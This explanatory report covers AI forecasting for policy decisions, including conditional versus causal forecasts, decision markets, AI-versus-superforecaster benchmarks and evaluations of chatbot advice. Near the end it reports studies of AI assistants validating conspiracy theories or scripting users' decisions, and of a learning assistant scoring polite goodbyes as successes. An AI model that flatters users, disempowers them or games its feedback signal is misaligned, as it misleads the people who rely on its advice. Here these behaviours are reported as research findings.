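The law cuts the risk by more than a fifth, but the conditional forecasts, 49% with the law and 9% without it, make the law appear to greatly increase the risk. Both the causal estimates and the conditional forecasts are correct. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for giving these conditional forecasts, so a good track record doesn't protect against mistaking them for the law's effect.

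The distortion can also hide an effect completely. If the probability of the law passing after a shock were 1.4% instead of 50%, both conditional forecasts would be about 9.4%, even though the law would be just as useful. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition has no bearing on the outcome. This inference is safe only if nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome.

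Models that forecast from numerical data have the same problem. Businesses give them two planned series of prices or doses and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of changing the plan. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested four such models and found that they forecast what usually accompanies a plan, not what the plan would cause.

### Futarchy

People who wanted to govern by forecasts faced this problem long before language models. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson described betting markets for advising decisions, and he later named a form of government built on them *futarchy*. Under his proposal in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure or the environment. Anyone could then bet on how a proposed policy would affect that measure. If market prices clearly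 indicated that the policy would raise welfare, it would become law.

The market's estimates come from two sets of bets on national welfare. One set counts only if the policy passes and the other only if it is rejected, and bettors get their money back if their set doesn't count. The prices give an estimate of welfare with the policy and another without it, and the policy passes if the estimate with the policy is clearly higher. Hanson argues that these estimates can be trusted because people who know little lose money and stop betting, while anyone who spots a bias can profit by correcting it.

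These prices are conditional forecasts, so critics object that they reveal correlation rather than causation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made an early, general version of this objection. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), gave an example from a real market that used internet points instead of money. Its prices implied an 18% chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% otherwise. A no-fly zone might well have led to escalation, but declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things.

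Dynomight uses two coins to show that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this, even though only the prices can then influence the choice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A contract pays $1 for heads, and the organizers flip only the coin whose contracts cost more. Coin A is slightly the better choice. Suppose, however, that traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, it won't be flipped, and they will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will receive $1. Paying 90 cents for a coin B contract therefore brings an expected profit of 0.59 × 10, or about 6 cents, even though the coin has only a 59% chance of landing heads.

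Someone then ran this as a real market and revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Traders did bid coin B far above coin A, although the prices were right by the end. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He advises avoiding that sequence. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a market just before each possible time, with "wait" as one of the options.

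In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. He would therefore make the time of the decision clear and either let insiders trade or let the market decide directly. These measures are plausible for a company choosing whether to dismiss its chief executive. It is harder to see how to apply them to a national law, which takes months to negotiate while news keeps arriving.

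### Ways to get a causal answer

One can ask an AI forecaster directly what a policy will cause, even if nobody will ever be able to settle the answer. This is an advantage over a market, which has to pay out on something observable. FutureSearch sells a product based on this, called *decision forecasts*. FutureSearch adds instructions for the model to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast each alternative as a separate hypothetical.

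FutureSearch attaches four conditions:

- A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts reasoning about what must have happened to make its members agree.
- The decider supplies the relevant context.
- The decision is soon, so that the forecaster needn't guess what will happen in the meantime.
- The decision is hard to undo. Otherwise "no law this month" may just mean a law next month.

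The second and third requirements are close to Hanson's advice about sharing information and setting the moment of decision. Grantmaking naturally meets all four, but most legislation fails at least the first and the last. FutureSearch acknowledges that it didn't fix the AI pause example, but its documentation still recommends decision forecasts for choices by a regulator or a government, which seems to conflict with the requirement of a single decider.

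The company describes the approach as "not grounded in theory". Its evidence is that the model's written reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser, and that the underlying forecaster has a track record. But that record comes from questions with observable answers. It can't show that 39% and 70% are the right numbers for ControlAI with and without $1 million, because only one of those two cases will happen.

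A more systematic remedy is to ask for many conditional forecasts and combine them. If Z stands for the prior causes that affect both the policy and the outcome, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over every possible state z. This is the calculation that gave 7.3% and 9.4% above, with the shock as Z. With ten yes-or-no causes there are 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but only costs an AI user some extra computing. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. AI forecasters had also done markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, and this method relies on them heavily.

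It also requires a list of causes that includes everything that influences both the law and the damage, but nothing that the law itself changes. If we held fixed how fast companies develop AI, for example, we would remove one of the main ways in which a pause might work. A forecaster told that a pause passed with no shock may also infer that some other upheaval occurred that isn't on the list. Even when a model is given a cause, it may not use it well. When *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* supplied the hidden cause to the numerical models, three of them still got the answer wrong, while ordinary regression got it right.

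Careful timing removes part of the problem. If we ask about a company's share price two years after it dismisses its chief executive next month, the later price can't have caused the dismissal. But a hidden motive for the dismissal could also affect the price. Hanson has also suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random. We could similarly ask an AI to compare what would happen if a law narrowly passed with what would happen if it narrowly failed. In the invented case, though, a near-tie would suggest a shock, so the answer would mostly show what the law does after a shock.

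The reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight proposes rolling a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decider chooses freely, perhaps following the market's prices. On 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Because the coin flip carries no information about shocks or motives, forecasts for that case estimate what the policy would cause. Hanson thinks it would be less wasteful to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, though he accepts that this could still bias the estimates for adopting a policy.

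Randomness in the decision also matters for honest forecasting. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers, A and B. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. Correcting A's figure earns the expert nothing, because the manager will hire B and cancel the bets on A. The expert does better by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the correction pays.

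Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honesty in every such case only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Scores for unlikely options have to be larger to compensate, so the score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. Making bad choices rarer therefore raises the organizer's maximum possible payout. AI forecasters don't need to be paid, but developers who train them on the results of real decisions can also score forecasts only for the options that someone chose.

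Randomized trials suit programs with more applicants than places, as in Boston. They also let researchers score causal forecasts. Vivalt's most recent model had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on effects that came mostly from such trials. But few governments would randomize a national law, and nobody should want NATO to randomize a no-fly zone. For decisions that nobody can randomize or repeat, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds, which researchers can replay with and without an intervention.

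### What governments do now

Governments have mostly used AI for more modest jobs. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025). It found that use in policy evaluation "remains limited" and identified only early applications.

The examples in the OECD's *Policy evaluation* mainly involve processing large amounts of material. Norway's auditor general used machine learning to classify more than 300,000 police cases for an audit of the fight against cybercrime. The World Bank looked for patterns of success and failure in 392 project reports, and the European Commission has a tool that summarizes policy documents in all the EU's official languages. The OECD and its partners analyzed over 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries to find combinations that had reduced emissions.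 None of these examples involves forecasting what a proposed policy would cause. The OECD lists forecasting impacts and simulating alternatives among the uses that governments have yet to develop.

The closest example in the OECD's review is an estimate of what a policy had already caused. Britain taxed the carbon emissions of all its fossil-fuel power plants, so there were no untaxed plants to compare them with. Three economists combined machine learning with economic theory to predict what would have happened without the tax, and used the prediction to estimate the tax's costs and its effect on emissions. Some academics hope that cheaper evaluations of this kind will let governments adjust policies almost in real time. The OECD thinks this will require better data and evaluators who understand AI. It notes that the training governments offer their staff is mostly about AI in general.

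## How accurate AI forecasts are, and at what horizon

An official who receives an AI forecast needs to know how accurate similar forecasts have been. A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how difficult the questions were. On ForecastBench, a large public test of AI forecasters, about half of the questions taken from betting and forecasting sites have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A forecaster who copies those prices will score well on these questions but might do badly on one that divides the experts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a score is therefore most informative when compared with the scores of people whose ability we already understand.

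A fair comparison of forecasters gives everyone the same questions and collects their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The information they had and how far ahead they were forecasting also matter.

### Contests between AI and people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, about events that people are already forecasting on sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Because forecasters join at different times and face different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for the difficulty of their questions.

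In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

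The statistical test behind this finding gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so chance could easily explain the differences. This doesn't show that the two sides are equally accurate, because a test with few questions may miss a real difference.

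Metaculus runs a separate contest called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That lead is tiny on the contest's logarithmic scale, where a 20-point lead means that one team gave roughly a fifth more probability to what actually happened.

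| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The fall from 20 points to about 1 is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure, but the change between spring and summer 2026 is well within that uncertainty. *FutureEval Spring Results* reported a 95% confidence interval from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37 points, so the data are compatible with a modest advantage for either side.

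These results describe the best AI systems. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points in the summer, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized AI forecasters. An official who is offered an AI system should therefore ask for that system's own forecasting record.

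In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. De Neufville now thinks AI is close to the best human performance, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

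### An old baseline and a price to copy

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which research has found to improve accuracy.

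A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a single model with the superforecasters' median favors the humans, because the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member of it. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. That round's results do not appear to have been published as of early December. Metaculus's contest avoids much of this problem because its professionals answer new questions each season. Good Judgment cited that contest as evidence that people still led "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in 2026.

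The other objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters much of the answer by including a recent market price in the instructions for each market question. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a copier would score. ForecastBench publishes its results on a scale called the Brier Index. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, always answering 50% earns 50 on this scale and perfect foresight earns 100. The figures for market questions in August 2026 were as follows:

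| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than always answering 50% when they couldn't see the market price. Seeing it improved their forecasts, but they still scored worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the market price would have.

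Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a harder standard, the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. Of these sets, 442 were significantly worse than the newer price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were better by a clear margin (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). With so many entries, luck alone might produce about two such results, and neither remains significant after correcting for this. But participants in the public argument had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

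The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so their comparison with AI was fair in that respect. The prices are a bigger problem for someone who wants to use the forecasts, because a city considering a preschool expansion, for example, won't find a market price for its effect on college enrolment. The baseline models' score of 51.5 probably understates AI's accuracy on such questions, because those models had neither market prices nor news. But the score of 76.6 may overstate it, because it was achieved with market prices.

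Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster only matched the market. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, the AI had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the company is describing its own product.

Dominus found that leaderboard scores are comparable only if they were published on the same date, because the scale shifts with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed.

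### Looking further ahead in a simulated world

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus's contest covers the horizons that matter most for policy. A system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts, and Metaculus's contest uses short-term questions.

ForecastBench-Sim tests long-range forecasts in a computer game instead of the real world. Lee and colleagues had the computer play every side in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. They stopped 11 games at turn 60 and wrote a report on each, with maps and about 300 lines of tables and events. A forecaster reads the report and predicts what the game will look like 30, 60 or up to 210 turns later. The answers are available immediately, and they can't have appeared in any model's training data.

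The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions ask for a number, such as how many cities a civilization will have. For these, the forecaster gives five values, ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast.

The Brier score can't grade such a forecast, so Lee and colleagues used the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

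CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual outcome, and F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome being z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared expression is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every z. A lower CRPS is better. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the actual outcome.

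Suppose two forecasters predict the number of cases in an outbreak. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of 100 cases and a 50% chance of 200. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 1,000. The actual number is 100.

| | Probability of more than 150 cases | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| B | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 × 900 = 144 |

B has a better Brier score on the yes-or-no question but a much worse CRPS, because B's alternative of 1,000 cases was very far from the truth and only the CRPS takes that distance into account.

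Across the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, the average forecast error (CRPS, scaled so that different quantities are comparable) rose 4.8-fold, from 0.134 at 30 turns to 0.639 at 210. The average Brier score on the yes-or-no questions rose much less, from 0.205 to 0.264, but the latter is slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had understood the reports.

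They were also overconfident. An outcome should fall below a forecaster's 10th percentile about one time in ten, but at the longest horizons, the civilizations' treasuries fell below it about half the time.

The 4.8-fold rise in error doesn't show how error grows over years, because a turn has no fixed length in real time. Some of the rise may also come from how the researchers scaled the errors. They divided them by the same fixed range at every horizon, so if cities and treasuries vary more late in the game, the errors will grow even if the forecaster's skill stays the same.

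Some evidence suggests that skill in the game carries over to the real world. Models that did well on the game's yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). The models were not compared with skilled people. In a pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

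The game also lets researchers score causal forecasts, which real history rarely allows. Lee and colleagues reloaded saved games, changed one thing, such as turning a civilization into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the computer play on. All nine models forecast the altered game more accurately when given information about the change, but only by 0.013 to 0.062 points on average.

A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its average Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the researchers added an empty condition, and 0.360 when the condition was the change to a republic. The last score is much worse than always answering 50%, and the model was clearly responding to the change, not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues present these trials as small demonstrations. The game also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, while people in a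 real country adapt to a new law.

### When more capable models forecast worse

Yes-or-no scores can hide a serious fault in long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared 28 models' rankings on an index of general capability with their accuracy in the same game. More capable models tended to be more accurate when forecasting numbers 30 turns ahead (correlation +0.67), but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42).

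On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. They also did better when the researchers converted the numerical forecasts for the quantities most likely to collapse into yes-or-no forecasts and scored those, so the wording of the questions does not explain the difference between yes-or-no and numerical results. Someone choosing a model by its yes-or-no record could therefore pick a worse one for predicting amounts.

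The errors came from the top of the forecast range. More capable models detected fast growth in a treasury or population and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts to match, which left those forecasts far too high when a war or collapse ended the growth. Their 10th-percentile forecasts hardly changed with capability, so they were no worse at accounting for a possible crash.

Because a game has many interacting parts, Merrill and colleagues repeated the test with simple artificial data. They generated 50 epidemics from a standard mathematical model, in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure brings them down. The AI models received the first 60 steps as bare numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When the researchers replaced the exponential growth with linear growth and kept the same kind of crash, the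 correlation became +0.61. The problem therefore requires faster-than-linear growth followed by a break, because continuing an exponential curve for too long produces enormous errors.

Correlations across many companies' models can't show why the more capable ones do worse, so the researchers compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that differed in size and in whether they had received the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Greater size and the further training each increased long-range errors, and the errors were largest when the two were combined.

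The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation. But the researchers chose these examples knowing that the growth had ended. The examples show that the failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The measles data are better evidence on that point because Merrill and colleagues used every American measles season from 1928 to 1962 with good enough records, whether severe or mild. The data comprised 1,339 series from individual states and territories, and each model saw 12 weeks of cases. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (+0.64), but this advantage had disappeared by eight weeks, and at 20 weeks they were less accurate (−0.41). The 20-week estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.03), so the true effect could be anything from strong to negligible. Yes-or-no scores did not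 show this reversal.

The effect did not appear for influenza, where the correlations were +0.14 in modern data and +0.22 in historical data, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the explanation, because even the most explosive flu epidemics in the records overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. But the historical flu test included only seven models, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

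Telling a model what the numbers represent weakened or reversed the negative correlation. For COVID-19, naming the country and the start date changed it from −0.49 to +0.39. The same information removed most of the effect for house prices. For measles, one sentence identifying the data as cases of a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

Naming the subject made no difference to forecasts of hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still extended the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

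How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. In the measles data, the capable models' high estimates were more accurate in severe seasons but less accurate in the more common mild ones. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep in reserve might accept that trade-off, but a finance ministry forecasting average costs would not. The experiments also gave models only numbers or short reports, with no ability to search and often little room to reason. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. More reasoning alone may not help, because in the game the effect was stronger among models that reasoned before answering.

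An official can guard against the problem by asking for a full range instead of the probability of crossing one threshold, and by telling the forecaster what the series measures. ForecastBench planned to add questions of this kind in fall 2026.

### Conditional questions and AI progress

AI forecasters that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on the conditional ("if") questions that policy requires. In a Forecasting Research Institute test from about late 2025, AI forecasters did markedly worse on conditional questions. Alexander writes that the models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts he spoke to thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but they expect gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test.

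The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* should add to the real-world record on causal questions. It invites teams to forecast the results of randomized social science trials from the researchers' plans. The first round opens in December 2026, and the pilot has $500,000 in prizes. Most trials measure effects over a few years at most, so the tournament will add less to the record on long-horizon questions.

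Forecasts of AI progress have instead been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against events of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Alexander reports that, as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%.

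Todd also forecast too little progress, and attributes this to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster improvement that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Some experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI is a special case.

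In the measles and hyperinflation data, models erred by extrapolating a fast trend for too long, whereas Todd's error on AI progress was to doubt that a fast trend would continue. An official therefore can't correct long-range forecasts by always adjusting them toward the trend or always away from it.

### Checking forecasts that resolve in decades

An official who can't wait for the outcome can still run partial checks on an AI forecaster. The most direct, called backtesting or pastcasting, is to ask it about past events as if their outcomes were still unknown and score the answers immediately.

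The main danger is *leakage*, when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The model may have read about the event in training, or, if it can search the web, it may find an article with an old date that contains later additions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other studies, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend they didn't know.

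The review also describes a premature claim of success based on backtesting. An AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). But its developers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction the AI scored 0.0999, and a later check on other questions did not reproduce the result. Search results with wrong dates may also have leaked answers to the AI.

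A sound backtest uses only events that happened after the model's training ended, and lets the model search only material from before each forecast. These rules work for horizons of months. To test a twenty-year forecast made in 2005, we would need a model trained on nothing written since then. Someone could train one, but it would have far less text to learn from than current models, so its accuracy would be a poor guide to theirs.

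Another possibility is a *consistency check*, which tests whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. No outcome is necessary. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of something happening by 2040, the chance of it happening by 2050 can't be lower. Conditional forecasts must also agree with ordinary ones:

P(Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) + P(Y | not X) × P(not X)

In the AI pause example, the model gave a 62% chance of disaster if the law passed, 8% if it didn't, and a 1.5% chance of the law passing. Together, these figures imply an overall chance of disaster of 0.62 × 0.015 + 0.08 × 0.985, or about 8.8%. If the model gave 20% when asked directly, at least one of its figures would be wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest adding such checks to their game.

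Failing a consistency check is good evidence of a problem, but a forecaster can pass with a consistent but mistaken view of the world, so passing is only weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gives the same 62% and 8% as the causal effect of the law would also pass, despite answering the wrong question.

The remaining check is to forecast *intermediate milestones*, events on the way to the distant outcome. Todd mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, but its creators estimate that events overall have moved only 70 to 90% as fast. A single milestone can therefore be misleading, and it is better to set several in advance than to pick them afterwards.

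Milestones can also mislead, as Boston's later test scores did, so it helps to ask the forecaster beforehand how each milestone would change the long-range forecast. If weak test scores would barely change it but rising suspensions would lower it a lot, the official learns which early results to collect and can later check whether the forecast changes as predicted.

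## Judging advice by what happened to the person who took it

Someone who leaves a secure job on a chatbot's advice may or may not be glad of it five years later, depending partly on what they wanted. To find out, an evaluator has to decide whom to ask and when. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating someone gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences.

| Who judges, and when | Cost | What it misses |
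|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | Almost nothing | Everything that happens after the conversation |
| An AI grader, at once | Very little, once experts have supplied examples to check it against | Whether the person acted on the advice and benefited |
| The user, weeks or years later | Long delays, and payments to keep people in the study | What would have happened without the advice |
| An evaluator shown simulated consequences | Computing | Whatever the simulation gets wrong |

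Immediate ratings of advice mostly measure how it came across. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers had designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. They would probably have rated the advice favorably if asked right then.

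A good rating doesn't show that the advice had an effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the conditions.

Developers can also infer satisfaction from the user's next message, which *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) calls hindsight. That message can reveal that an answer was in the wrong format, but it comes too soon to reveal a bad career move. Politeness can also mislead a model that learns this way. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) had a simulated shopping assistant learn from realistic customer reactions. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the system had counted one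 to three polite goodbyes from unsuccessful customers as successes.

### A trial that asked again later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed up with people two to three weeks after a chatbot advised them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth chatted about a hobby. The eight advice groups differed in whether the researchers told the model to emphasize safety, told it to suggest concrete steps, and gave it the person's details.

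At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. More than 60% of people followed advice that an AI grader had rated as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, so people were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were high.

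The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting benefit over casual conversation is probably small. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved later well-being, but only to the level of the hobby group.

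People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more than people who didn't, but the corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17 points. Without the hobby group, the trial could easily have seemed to show that the advice worked. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, or people who like to give encouraging answers may report both.

The trial is a limited test of advice because participants reported their own behavior and three weeks is too soon to know whether a career change was wise. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers have since extended the trial to 6,474 people and two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the new version, 75 to 79% of the advice groups followed the advice, compared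 with 55.4% of the hobby group, and again there was no lasting advantage in well-being.

Immediate and later results can also differ when people use AI for longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI that sought a relationship with its users put them in a better mood than AI that avoided one, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and a month of use brought no lasting benefit to well-being.

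### What the transcripts could show

Luettgau and colleagues also used an AI grader to check every reply for harm. They built it by training a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of sample replies that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The grader distinguished safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy.

That figure is for fairly clear cases, because the two categories left out replies rated 2. Agreement among the experts was only slight to fair, with scores between 0.11 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the replies that divided the experts most. When the grader had to choose among all five levels, its accuracy was 70%.

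When the grader flagged a reply during the trial, the system replaced it before the participant could see it. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

Someone with only these grades would have concluded that the advice was safe, which was probably right for this kind of conversation. They couldn't have discovered that it brought no lasting benefit, because the grader was trained to detect departures from professional standards, and advice can meet those standards and still leave a person no better off. Training a grader to score helpfulness instead would not fully solve this, since the transcript ends before the person acts on the advice. Stylistic features such as length and a confident tone can also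 sway LLM judges.

### When advice changes the judge

Asking people later whether advice was good works poorly if the advice has changed how they judge it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

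A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include Claude confirming a conspiracy theory, declaring a user's partner toxic, or writing a breakup message for the user to send word for word. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate or severe ratings, it also looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

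More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with "moderate". The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

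The researchers also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions more often than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages that Claude had scripted, but it remained above average when they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

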